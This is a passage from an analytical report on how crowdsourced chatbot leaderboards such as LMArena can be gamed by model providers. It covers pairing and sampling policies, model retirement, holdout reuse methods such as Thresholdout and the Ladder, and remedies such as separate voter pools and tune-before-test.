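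An audit is still useful for security because it indicates how little an attacker would need to do. In the Arena data, adding nine well-chosen votes was enough to change the leader. The platform could also use an audit to find the votes that most need checking.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside Arena can do a lot with its public data, but the data is limited. Bakshi and colleagues studied related models using the battle log, two public datasets of conversations, and preference data from other sources. The battle log that Chen and colleagues used ends in August 2024 and contains no prompts, and the larger conversation dataset covers only April to July 2025.

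| Test | What outsiders can use | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated and fresh prompts | Public conversations, or the log's label for very common prompts | All earlier prompts, before Arena removes duplicates |
| Other leaderboards | Published scores | Scores of unreleased variants |
| Before and after release | Daily public scores and vote totals | Results of private tests, and separate fresh votes |
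| Same model twice | Public votes divided by week, or two entries of their own model | Repeat entries of other companies' models |
| Decay | The battle log, up to August 2024 | Dated votes for most current models |
| Influence audit | Any public set of votes | The full set behind today's ranking |

These gaps most affect the comparison of repeated and fresh prompts. Arena removes duplicates before it releases conversations, so some of the repeated prompts this comparison needs most are missing. The battle log keeps duplicates but marks only the very common ones. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* comes with a public sample of prompts and their closest earlier matches. Outsiders can use the sample to judge the matching method, but not to test every model.

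The log still allows a rough historical test. Chen and colleagues' data include 115,020 votes on very common prompts, or about 2,200 for the average frozen model. Comparing these votes with the same model's other votes would give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for each model.

Arena could run the stronger tests without publishing anyone's prompts. It could publish each model's win rates on repeated and fresh prompts, and its scores before and after release, with uncertainty intervals. Outsiders would have to trust Arena's calculations unless an independent auditor could inspect the raw logs.

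### Why a positive result doesn't prove intent

Several positive results together would be much stronger evidence of overfitting than any one alone. If a model did unusually well on repeated prompts, scored far above what independent tests predicted, and lost ground as the prompts changed, overfitting would be the most likely explanation. But these results would not show whether the provider copied arena prompts on purpose, bought a dataset without knowing that it contained them, or kept whichever training run people liked best.

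Telling these apart requires evidence of what the provider did, such as its training data, selection rules and internal messages. Meta's announcement had described Maverick's arena entry as a separate version, so nobody needed a statistical test to establish that.

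## Rules for which models meet, and how often

An arena picks two models for every prompt. Its pairing rule determines how many votes each model collects, and so how precise the scores are. The rule also determines how much data each provider receives, because the site sends the prompt to both models. A rule that makes the scores more precise can therefore concentrate the data among a few companies.

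When Chiang and colleagues launched the arena in 2023, they paired models they expected to be close in strength. To get votes on more of the possible pairs, they soon switched to uniform sampling, which gives every model the same chance of being picked. By January 2024 they were again concentrating votes on models of similar strength and had worked out a formula for choosing pairs.

### Active sampling

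The formula, which Chiang and colleagues call active sampling, makes the chance of drawing a pair proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair's win rate:

chance of drawing a pair ∝ √(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and V is the variance of their results, which is 0.25 for evenly matched models. The first term is the current standard error of the win rate, and the second is the standard error after another vote. For two evenly matched pairs, in percentage points:

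| Past votes on the pair | Standard error now | After one more vote | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0000 | 4.9752 | 0.0248 |
| 1,000 | 1.5811 | 1.5803 | 0.0008 |

The site would draw the first pair about 31 times as often as the second. The formula also favours close contests, but less strongly. If one model wins 90% of the time, V is 0.09, and the reduction is 60% as large as for an evenly matched pair with the same number of votes.

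Chiang and colleagues tested active sampling on simulated votes, using model strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates to a set precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and active sampling needed 4,400. To do the same for the scores, which determine the ranking, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and active sampling needed 16,400, a saving of only about 5%. The Bradley–Terry fit estimates each model's score from votes against all its opponents, so extra votes on a pair with few votes improve the precision of the scores less than that of the pair's win rate.

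Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using active sampling and urged it to start, partly because the formula does not depend on who made a model. But active sampling would give new models a large share of the battles. Suppose 100 evenly matched models have 1,000 votes on every pair, and an equally good model joins them. Once the new model has 10 votes against each opponent, or 1,000 in all, active sampling would still put it in about 95% of battles. After 10,000 votes in all, it would be in 39%, compared with 2% under uniform sampling. A provider that kept entering new variants would therefore receive most of the arena's prompts, unless Arena also limited the number of variants, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

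### Sampling rates in early 2025

According to Singh and colleagues, Arena committed in December 2024 to a consistent sampling rate across models. The battles they collected from January to March 2025 suggest that it didn't keep that commitment. For each provider, they found the highest share of a single day's battles that any one of its models appeared in. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 17.9% for Meta, but only 3.3% for Reka, a small AI company.

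These maximums exaggerate the usual differences. The researchers collected about 150 battles a day, so the daily figures vary a good deal by chance, and a provider with more models is more likely to have an unusually high one. If a provider had five models that each truly appeared in 5% of battles, chance would raise the highest daily figure over the whole period to about 10%, but it couldn't plausibly produce 34%.

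A high sampling rate also makes fake voting easier. Someone who wants to vote for a particular model has to wait until the site draws it, which takes about three battles on average at a rate of 34% and about 30 at 3.3%.

Soon after the paper appeared, The Decoder reported that Arena was reviewing proposals for a fairer way of choosing which models to show. The policy that LMArena published on 27 May 2025 gave a model a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and a weight of 1 after that. Models in the overall top ten had a weight of 3, which LMArena said would give visitors the best experience.

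In a pool of 50 models, made up of five new models, the top ten and 35 others, each new model would appear in about 11% of battles, each top-ten model in 7% and each of the others in 2%. These weights can't explain a rate of 34% in a pool of ordinary size. Even if the pool contained only one new model and the top ten, the new model would appear in about 28% of battles. Arena must have favoured some models more strongly on some days in early 2025.

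The extra weight for new models made sense because it shortened the period when their scores were least reliable, and it ended at 3,000 votes. The extra weight for top-ten models lasted as long as they stayed there, although they often had plenty of votes already. It also rewarded gaming, because a provider that got a model into the top ten by fitting it to the arena would then receive three times as many prompts for it, which it could use to fit its next model.

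### The policy in 2026

By April 2026, Arena's policy described the sampling of public models as "typically uniform", with exceptions such as sampling new or leading models more often. The current policy still allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" but no longer gives that example or any weights, so readers can't tell from it whether leading models still get more battles.

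Both versions require at least one public model in every battle, and only public models in at least 20% of battles. Private variants are therefore scored only against models on the public leaderboard, so a provider can't raise one private variant's score with wins over another.

The rule does little to limit how much data a provider can collect. Private variants can appear in up to 80% of battles. If one company owned all the variants at that limit, it would receive at least 80% of the prompts, even though its variants filled only 40% of the places in battles. That is an extreme case, but the policy sets no lower cap for a single provider.

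### What reweighting can correct

Arena's claim that its sampling leaves the scores unbiased depends on reweighting, which Chiang and colleagues designed to estimate what the scores would be if every pair of models met equally often.

Suppose model A wins 60% of 900 battles against model X and 45% of 100 battles against model Y, and X and Y have equal scores from their many other battles. If every vote counts equally, A wins 58.5% of the time and leads X and Y by about 60 points. Reweighting counts each vote from the battles against Y nine times as much as each vote from the battles against X, which lowers A's win rate to 52.5% and its lead to about 17 points. The site can no longer raise A's score by giving it more battles against X, but the confidence interval becomes about two-thirds wider.

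This correction matters because real models do better against some opponents than their scores predict. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, A would do equally well against two opponents with the same score, and the correction would be unnecessary.

Reweighting can't supply votes on pairs of models that have never met. It divides by the probability of drawing a pair, and Chiang and colleagues note that their method requires this probability to stay above zero. When Arena retires a model, the probability falls to zero for every pair that includes it. The 427 models on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 form 90,951 possible pairs, and many of the older models left before the newer ones arrived. For those pairs, the fit relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

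The correction also doesn't change which prompts the votes came from. If one pair has 50 votes from 2024 and another has 500 from 2026, each old vote counts ten times as much as each new one. The stronger reweighting that Arena adopted in July 2025 can therefore give more influence to votes on prompts that visitors no longer send.

Finally, reweighting happens after the battles, when providers have already received the prompts. A company whose models appeared in 30% of battles keeps all that data, however little weight each vote gets. Arena's claim therefore reasonably addresses the complaint that some models meet more often than others, provided every pair has some votes, but not the complaint about unequal access to data.

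### Which models Arena retires

Retiring a model reduces its sampling rate to zero. Of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues studied, 205 were officially retired or had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. About 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with nearly 90% of open ones, so a proprietary model was almost twice as likely to remain in use.

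The paper also states that 205 models were "silently deprecated" and that 64% of them were open. That would make 131 open models, but the study included only 124. The separate rates imply about 110, or 54%. The 64% would be possible if the 205 included the 47 officially retired models, leaving 158 that Arena had retired without notice.

LMArena promised in its reply to mark retired models clearly, and it has been committed to a public list since June 2025. The grounds for retirement remain broad. LMArena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series exists, or when several providers offer cheaper models with better overall scores. Singh and colleagues criticised an earlier version of these criteria because it didn't define a "series" or specify which prices to compare. Because the criteria use the overall score, a model with a score inflated by gaming could also help push out one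 that wasn't gamed, or one that is unusually good in a less common language.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models separately. This would keep the three groups in balance, but Arena would sometimes drop a proprietary model that was better than the open models it kept. A provider could also protect its older models by entering weak ones to fill the bottom 30%, unless Arena limited near-identical entries.

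### Retirement while prompts change

Retiring a model can distort the ranking of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first task, and the next 1,000 moved towards the second. One run kept all four models throughout, and another removed D halfway. Removing D changed the order of the others, with B and C ranking higher and A lower than in the run that kept D.

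B benefited because it no longer met D on the task where D was stronger. If each half had contained only one kind of task and D had stayed for the whole run, B would have won 55% of their battles, a lead of about 35 points. With D gone after the first half, B's record against it would have stayed at 90%, a lead of about 382 points.

The simulation shows how such an error can arise, but not how large it is in a real arena. The researchers chose an extreme reversal between tasks, and D was one of only three opponents for each model. They also used Arena's older ranking code. LMArena says its current package handles models with few battles better, but that wouldn't have helped here, because no weighting of B's old battles against D can show how B would do against D on the second task.

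Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one. That ranking averages the first and second tasks, so it isn't the best guide to the second either. An arena could instead calculate its main ranking from recent votes and keep a separate historical ranking for retired models. The recent ranking would have wider confidence intervals, but every model in it would face roughly the same mix of prompts.

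Removing a retired model's old votes can change the ranks of the models that remain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues took 57,477 Arena votes and removed the 6.2% that came from the most influential model's battles. Of the other 63 models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. The change in the rank correlation implies that only about 29 of the 1,953 remaining pairs swapped order, so most of these moves were small. Arena normally keeps counting battles with retired models towards the remaining models' scores, which avoids this particular disruption.

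### Keeping the models connected

Retirement can also break the chain of battles that the Bradley–Terry fit needs between old and new models. Even an unbroken chain isn't enough if one group of models won every battle against the rest, because moving the two groups' scores further apart always improves the fit. The mathematician Lester Ford showed this in 1957.

Singh and colleagues illustrated the problem with seven simulated models and 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the correct order when every model could meet every other, but ranked the lower four wrongly when only certain pairs could meet. They warn that retiring models could divide Arena's models in this way, but don't show that it has.

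Two groups of models are unlikely to lose all connection while some models stay in the pool for months and meet both older and newer ones. Weak links are a more realistic problem. If two groups were connected only by 100 battles between one evenly matched pair, the gap between the groups would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±68 points. Thousands of votes within each group wouldn't narrow it.

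An arena could prevent this by permanently keeping a few models of different strengths and giving each a small share of battles. Open-weight models would suit this best, because the arena could run them itself and their makers couldn't change or withdraw them. That is a good reason not to retire open-weight models faster than proprietary ones.

### Choosing battles to improve one score

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested another way of choosing pairs, which estimates how much each possible battle would reduce the uncertainty in one model's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote on two evenly matched models gives about 2.8 times as much information about their scores as a vote on a pair where one model wins 90% of the time. The method therefore tends to choose opponents of similar strength, even if they have already met often.

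For each of seven datasets, the researchers chose a strong, a middling and a weak competitor, then added 12 battles to improve each one's score. On average, this influence-guided method narrowed the confidence intervals more than active sampling did. In one dataset it narrowed them by 0.72%, compared with 0.54% for active sampling. In another, active sampling did better, narrowing them by 0.39%, compared with 0.28% for the influence-guided method.

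These gains are small, as expected when 12 battles are added to thousands, and the test used no new votes. The researchers gave each added battle to the competitor with the higher score. The result is fair evidence that an arena can do better than active sampling when measuring a particular model, but it doesn't show how many votes the method would save over a whole leaderboard. Like active sampling, the method ignores how much data each provider receives. If a model met mainly close rivals, its score would also depend more on how it happened to do against those few opponents.

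### Limiting how much each provider receives

An arena could give providers equal exposure by drawing two providers first, then one model from each. With 20 providers and 10,000 battles a day, each provider would fill 1,000 of the 20,000 places. A provider with one model would collect 1,000 votes on it daily, while a provider with ten would need ten days to collect that many on each. Entering more variants would bring a provider no extra data and would slow the testing of each one.

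However, visitors would see a small provider's only model as often as all of Google's models together, even if that model already had more votes than it needed. Companies could also gain a larger share by entering models through partners.

A more practical approach is to sample public models uniformly and give each provider an equal allowance of battles for private tests. Each private variant would need a minimum number of votes. If a provider split 6,000 votes evenly between two identical variants, luck would raise the better score by about 4 points on average. If it split them among six identical variants, luck would raise the best score by about 14 points.

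A cap on each provider's total share of data would also cover public models. The cap should count prompts instead of places in battles. Each prompt goes to two models, so a provider with 10% of the places would receive about 19% of the prompts if models were paired without regard to who made them. To keep a provider to 10% of the prompts, the arena would have to limit it to about 5% of the places.

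Even a strict cap on each provider's share of prompts would reduce the differences between providers more than it would reduce overfitting. In the fine-tuning experiment by Singh and colleagues, about 50,000 arena examples produced most of the gain. At 10,000 battles a day, a provider limited to 10% of prompts would receive that many in 50 days. It would lack the other models' answers but could generate answers itself. A cap low enough to prevent this would leave many models with too few votes for a reliable score.

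### Publishing the sampling records

Singh and colleagues also want Arena to report regularly, for example quarterly, which models it tested, which it retired and how often each pair met. A useful record would list each battle's date, the two models and the probability with which the site drew that pair. Outsiders could then check both the sampling policy and the reweighting without seeing any prompts. The record could give each company's private variants a common code, so that readers could add up the variants' battles without learning the company's name.

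Arena once planned to publish much of this. In its policy of May 2025, LMArena said that from 1 July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, along with the models' identities. In its current policy, Arena promises to release only a fraction of the data.

Outsiders can use daily changes in a public model's vote total to estimate roughly how often Arena draws it, but Arena's changelog lists several events that would distort these estimates. In August 2025 the totals began to include battles against retired models, and in 2026 Arena gradually added votes from earlier months. Either change could raise a model's total even if Arena was not drawing it more often. The totals also leave out private variants that providers never release.

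Researchers could partly check a published record by running battles on the site, as Singh and colleagues did, and comparing the results with the stated rates. With 5,000 battles, they could check a stated rate of 5% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Publishing the record a few months late would keep it from helping people find a particular model and vote for it. Of the measures considered here, publishing the record is probably the easiest to adopt, because it doesn't require Arena to change how it pairs models.

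## Withheld votes, delayed data and rotating prompts

Secret prompts guard against overfitting only the first time a provider's closed model is tested on them, because the provider runs the model on its own servers and the test leaves every prompt in its logs. Scale AI, which also ranks models on private sets of prompts, lists a model only if its maker has not encountered the prompts before. Under such a rule, a leaderboard needs new prompts whenever a previously tested provider releases another model.

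After a battle, a provider knows the prompt and its own model's answer, but the arena can withhold the rival's answer and the vote. The arena can also delay publishing its data and hold back prompts that no model has answered yet. A follow-up question can still reveal the vote if it arrives with the answer that won the previous round. The arena could prevent this by letting the same two models continue, each with its own earlier answer.

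### How reusing a test inflates scores

Suppose a competition scores k models on n hidden questions. If the competitors chose all k models without seeing any results, then

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true value. Testing more models makes little difference to this margin. Even with 10,000 models, there is the same chance that every score is within 2.5 points.

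This formula no longer holds once competitors use their scores to design the next entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. A competitor submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer among them for each question. With 4,000 questions and 400 random sets, the combined entry would score about 57%, even if the competitor knew nothing about the subject. The inflation grows with √(k/n), much faster than the error in the formula above.

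Test scores can be inflated even without an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated random labels that no method could predict more than 50% of the time. They simulated an analyst who picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the holdout. A classifier combining these variables scored over 63% on the same holdout.

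### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a procedure they call Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but reaches the holdout only through the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, report the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout score with some random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
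4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold. An analyst who hasn't overfitted learns only that the two scores are close, which reveals very little about the holdout. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels.

The guarantee covers m checks with a budget of B, an allowed error of τ and a failure probability of β. It requires a holdout of about

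n = constant × (ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of checks appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can make a huge number of them. Increasing the budget, which limits how often the analyst can overfit, requires much more data.

An arena could treat the votes it shares with a provider as the training data and its withheld votes as the holdout. But under the proof's constants, 100 checks with a budget of 10, an allowed error of two percentage points and a 5% chance of failure would require about 350 million votes, which is far too many. Dwork and colleagues note that the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones.

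### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's simpler method reports a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between the two entries.

For two variants with 3,000 arena votes each, that is about nine rating points. A provider testing five variants might then see these results:

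| Variant | Measured score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| 2 | 1,486 | 1,480 |
| 3 | 1,478 | 1,480 |
| 4 | 1,495 | 1,495 |
| 5 | 1,499 | 1,495 |

The provider learns that the fourth variant is probably better than the first, but gets no credit for the small differences that are most likely to be due to luck.

The Ladder limits how much a competitor can learn, because a score can rise by the margin only so many times before it reaches the maximum. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, its error is at most a constant times

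(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The error bound grows very slowly with the number of entries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also proves that the data required grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. With 50 variants and 10,000 votes, the formula gives an error of about 11 percentage points before the unknown constant is applied. Arena's top model won 58% of its battles against the 20th-ranked model, eight points above an even split, so this guarantee is also too weak for an arena.

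The Ladder did better in practice than its guarantee suggests, largely resisting the simulated attack with random answers. Blum and Hardt also ran it on 1,785 real entries from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and the ranking barely changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking, but that contest had too little overfitting to test how much it helps a gamed one.

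The Ladder doesn't remove the luck in best-of-N selection. Blum and Hardt prove that no method using the same data can always keep the error below a constant times √(log k / n), even when competitors choose all their entries in advance. A variant can exceed the required margin by luck, so the arena still needs fresh votes to correct that variant's score.

The arena would also have to keep one ladder for each provider. If it kept one for each anonymous label, every new variant would start with no previous score to beat. Blum and Hardt's basic version likewise assumes that nobody competes under several accounts.

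### Where live votes don't fit the theory

Both proofs assume that the hidden data are independent draws from one unchanging population. But an arena's mix of prompts changes from month to month, and one person can cast many votes. Votes that the arena withheld in March could therefore give an inaccurate estimate of a model's performance in June, even if nobody had overfitted to them.

A competition also scores every entry on the same questions, while an arena scores each variant on its own new battles, and the results depend on the opponents. A provider would find it hard to use the random-answer attack to reconstruct hidden votes from its scores. It has more to gain from picking a lucky variant or learning what visitors generally like.

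In this theory, overfitting means only that a score differs from the one the whole population behind the data would give, so learning visitors' tastes doesn't count. If arena visitors in general prefer long answers, a wordy model's high score is correct by that standard. Withholding some of those visitors' votes can't show whether people elsewhere like the model less.

### Two pools of voters

An arena could assign each visitor at random to a feedback pool or an official pool, and keep them there. Only visitors in the feedback pool would test private variants, and the providers of those variants would receive the scores, conversations and votes from that pool. The public ranking would use only votes from the official pool.

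Kaggle divides its test data in a similar way. In the photo contest, the public leaderboard used 3,600 test items and the final ranking used the other 8,400. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the inflated entry scored only about 50% on labels that the public leaderboard hadn't used.

Arena already removes some of the luck in private testing by waiting for fresh votes after a model's release. With two pools, it could do this before launch. The provider would name the variant it intended to release, and Arena would test it in the official pool without telling the provider the result. Arena would publish the score at launch, whatever it was. Early press coverage would then use a score the provider hadn't selected.

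Separate pools would also stop some prompts from carrying over. A visitor who asks the same question every month would stay in one pool, so a provider that learned the question from the feedback pool wouldn't see it from that visitor in the official one. Famous riddles and visitors' general tastes would still appear in both pools, and providers would still receive official prompts through their public models, though without the votes.

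If the official pool had 70% of the visitors, confidence intervals would be about 20% wider. The arena would also have to recognise returning visitors. A random identifier in the browser would work for most of them without requiring a name, but someone with a phone and a laptop could end up in both pools. Accounts would prevent this but give visitors somewhat less privacy.

### Closed panels

Scale AI limits voting in its arena, SEAL Showdown, to its own pool of contributors in more than 100 countries. They vote voluntarily and without pay, in return for free use of models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

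A closed panel makes it harder for outsiders to organise fake votes, and the company can limit how much each person's votes count. Providers still see the prompts, because their servers have to answer them. Outsiders can't join the panel to check how it works, so they have to trust the company that runs it. Scale AI made written commitments on data confidentiality and users' privacy, but it had received $14.3 billion from Meta, one of the companies whose models it ranks, as OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* notes. An independent auditor would make such a panel easier to trust.

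### Coarse feedback

An arena could also give providers less precise scores, but mild rounding does little to prevent gaming. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack works even when scores are rounded to the nearest 1/√n, which is about 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000 questions.

Rounding scores also does little to prevent gains from best-of-N selection. A provider that tested 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, and picked the top scorer would gain 14 points from luck if the arena showed exact scores. If the arena rounded scores to the nearest ten and the provider picked at random among the variants tied for the top score, it would still gain 11 or 12 points.

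The arena could instead tell the provider only whether a variant clearly beats its previous best, as in the Ladder, and share the conversations without votes. The provider could still find, for example, that its model muddles dates in Portuguese, because it would see the answers. It would have more trouble measuring small gains, including real ones, so honest development would slow a little.

### Delayed data

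SEAL Showdown keeps recent data private for 60 days (Berkowitz, *SEAL Showdown*). Arena releases parts of its data periodically, but its policy sets no schedule. A delay makes public data less useful for gaming a leaderboard because old prompts are a poorer guide to the current mix of prompts.

Delaying the release of arena data mostly affects companies that rely on public data. A provider with models in the arena still immediately receives the prompts sent to those models, so a long delay would widen the largest providers' advantage over small laboratories unless the arena also limited how many prompts each provider receives. Delaying the release of votes and rivals' answers would help more, because providers don't automatically receive them.

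Delaying the data's publication takes little effort and gives the arena time to remove personal details. Researchers would have to wait two months to check a ranking, which seems reasonable.

### Prompts retired after one use

Some benchmarks deal with exposed prompts by replacing them. LiveBench regularly releases new questions, some drawn from recent datasets, and each has an answer that software can check without an AI judge, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page. Its makers overhauled its method around the start of 2026 to reduce gaming, according to AIgazine's *Claude 4.5 Opus Tops LiveBench Rankings with 76.20 Global Score*. Less than one point then separated the top three models, so a small difference in difficulty between old and new questions could have changed their order if they had answered different sets.

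An arena could adapt this method by running its tests in rounds:

1. Collect prompts from visitors who agree to later use, and show them to no provider.
2. Send the whole pool to every model on the same day.
3. Have people compare the answers, and score the models.
4. Publish the prompts and never score with them again.

Visitors want an answer at once, so before the round the arena could reply with open-weight models on its own servers. No provider would see the prompts until the round, when all would see them at the same time. The arena should also fix each subject's share of the pool, or people could flood the pool with prompts that suit one model.

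The main drawback is the number of votes needed. Giving 50 models 3,000 votes each takes 75,000 battles, about 13 days of traffic at Arena's rate in August 2024. The arena would have to retest old models in every round to compare them with new ones, and a model released just after a round would have to wait for the next. Many of the voters would also be judging answers to someone else's question, so they would have to guess what that person needed, for example from a letter about a broken boiler.

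Rotation also creates a privacy problem, because prompts would go to many more companies and then to strangers. The arena would need clear consent and would have to remove personal details before the round. The method therefore suits a separate leaderboard run a few times a year better than the main one.

### Counting only fresh prompts

A cheaper rule leaves the battles as they are and counts only the votes on fresh prompts. If 75% of prompts are fresh, as in Arena's 2024 data, confidence intervals widen by a factor of 1/√0.75, or about 15%. The loss adds up if the arena also uses two pools:

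| Votes that count | Share of votes | An interval of ±10 points becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 100% | ±10 |
| Fresh prompts only | 75% | ±11.5 |
| Official pool only | 70% | ±12 |
| Fresh prompts in the official pool | 52.5% | ±13.8 |

With both rules, the arena would need about 90% more votes to get back to ±10.

The arena can reduce this loss by checking new prompts only against older ones. A provider can't train on a question that first appeared yesterday, so there is little reason to discard it today. The study of prompt freshness also looked only for matches at least a week old.

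A better cut-off would be the release date of the newer model in the battle. If a riddle first appears in October, it can keep counting in battles between models that came out in March and September, since neither could have learned it from the arena. This works only if providers leave the models unchanged after release.

Scoring only fresh prompts would have its largest effect just after a launch, when stock test questions surge. The new model also has the fewest votes then, so losing some matters most. If only 60% of prompts were fresh, the model's confidence interval would be about 29% wider than if all votes counted.

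Besides exact duplicates, the rule discards rewordings and even the first copy of a prompt that matches an older one. With a loose matching threshold, it would also drop many ordinary requests, such as those for cover letters, that a general ranking ought to include. Someone could exploit this by submitting mathematics prompts in bulk so that later ones no longer counted as fresh. A provider that trained on the arena's subjects or its voters' tastes would keep its advantage even on fresh prompts.

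To apply the rule, the arena must store old prompts or their embeddings, which may conflict with visitors' requests to delete their data. A sensible first step would be to publish a score based only on new prompts beside the ordinary one, so readers could see which models' ranks depend on repeated prompts.

### Checking a ranking when votes are secret

Arena writes in its policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard using its public data. However, Arena releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can run its open-source code on that sample but cannot reproduce the published scores. Withholding more votes would make the leaderboard even harder to audit.

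An arena could commit to its data by publishing a hash of the full vote file on the day it publishes a ranking. When it released the votes later, anyone could check that they matched the hash and recalculate the scores. This would catch later changes to the file, but not fake votes already in it.

The arena could leave the prompts out of this file for privacy, but providers might still match votes to the prompts in their own logs. If a record gives the exact time and the two models, a provider could find the battle and learn which model won. Giving only the week of each vote would make this much harder. An auditor with access to the full records could check the exact times.

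### Giving every model the same training

All these rules limit what providers can learn. Another approach lets every model prepare equally, so that special preparation gives less of an advantage. It grew out of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which distinguishes training on a test's actual questions from training on the kind of task it contains. The paper doesn't treat training on the task as malpractice, but such training distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

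Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this distortion by fine-tuning 61 open-weight models on the training data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the training and 88% after it.

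Chen, Zhang and Hardt then asked how such training would change providers' incentives. In *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026), they model a leaderboard as a game in which each provider decides how much to spend on training for the benchmark. Its reward depends only on its rank. A provider in place r gains from overtaking the one above if

cost of overtaking < reward for place r − 1 − reward for place r

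When this holds for any provider, the game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies, meaning no set of spending decisions that every provider would keep given what the others spend. The provider in last place has no reason to spend money that doesn't raise its rank. The next one up then needn't spend anything to stay ahead, and so on to the top. So the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody spends, but then a provider can profit by overtaking a neighbour.

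The paper's abstract applies this result to current benchmarks in general, but the theorem covers only leaderboards where overtaking a competitor is worth the effort. The top of Arena's leaderboard probably meets this condition, since adjacent models are often one or two points apart.

Under the proposed rule, tune-before-test, the organiser gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Further training then brings smaller gains, so a provider needs more of it to overtake a rival. With enough shared training, no provider gains by spending on more, and the models rank in order of their underlying ability.

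Chen and colleagues illustrated this with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared training, some model could overtake the one ranked above it with just 18 extra training steps. After 3,000 shared steps, that would take 384,668 extra steps. Both figures come from fitted curves, so the larger one is only a rough guide, but the number of extra steps needed clearly rises steeply.

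The theory assumes that scores contain no noise, that ability is a single quantity, and that catching up never gets easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. In an arena, a provider can overtake a neighbour by luck, and shared training doesn't prevent that. Chen and colleagues list noisy scores as a subject for further work. They also acknowledge that the rule adds cost and may blur the difference between a model's ability and how well it adapts to the test.

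### Whether it could work for closed models

The organiser needs to change a model's weights, which it can't do directly with a closed model. It could upload the same examples to each company that offers fine-tuning as a service. But it couldn't check that the companies used the same training method, and they would see the data. Asking providers to do the training themselves would require even more trust.

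An arena also lacks suitable training data, because it has only answers that people preferred rather than the correct answers a typical benchmark provides. Training every model on winning answers would teach weaker models to copy stronger ones, which could improve their general ability as well as prepare them for the test. The choice of examples also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 percentage points.

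Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model then trains on the test questions and gets a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Changing the first example changed accuracy by less than one point. In published results, versions of a Qwen model that developers had trained for reasoning scored about 27 points higher on average than the base model. This method removed nearly all of that gap. One exception was a version trained on a stronger DeepSeek model's answers, which kept an advantage. But the method still changes the model's weights, and it relies on answers that can match exactly. A task such as writing a letter to a landlord has no majority answer to reward, because good letters all differ.

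A weaker version could work with closed models. The arena could give every model the same system prompt, describing what visitors tend to like and including a few winning answers. If a model's lead shrank, part of that lead probably came from already knowing those preferences. This would be easy to try, but a few examples may not make up for months of training, and models also differ in how well they follow instructions.

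Full tune-before-test is more practical as a separate check on open-weight models, which the arena can train and run itself. It would still be expensive. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each model and benchmark, which took 4,392 training runs on models with no more than 14 billion parameters. In an arena, each trained copy would also need at least a thousand human votes. The resulting ranking would help a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, but someone who wants to use a chatbot unmodified would still need the ordinary leaderboard.
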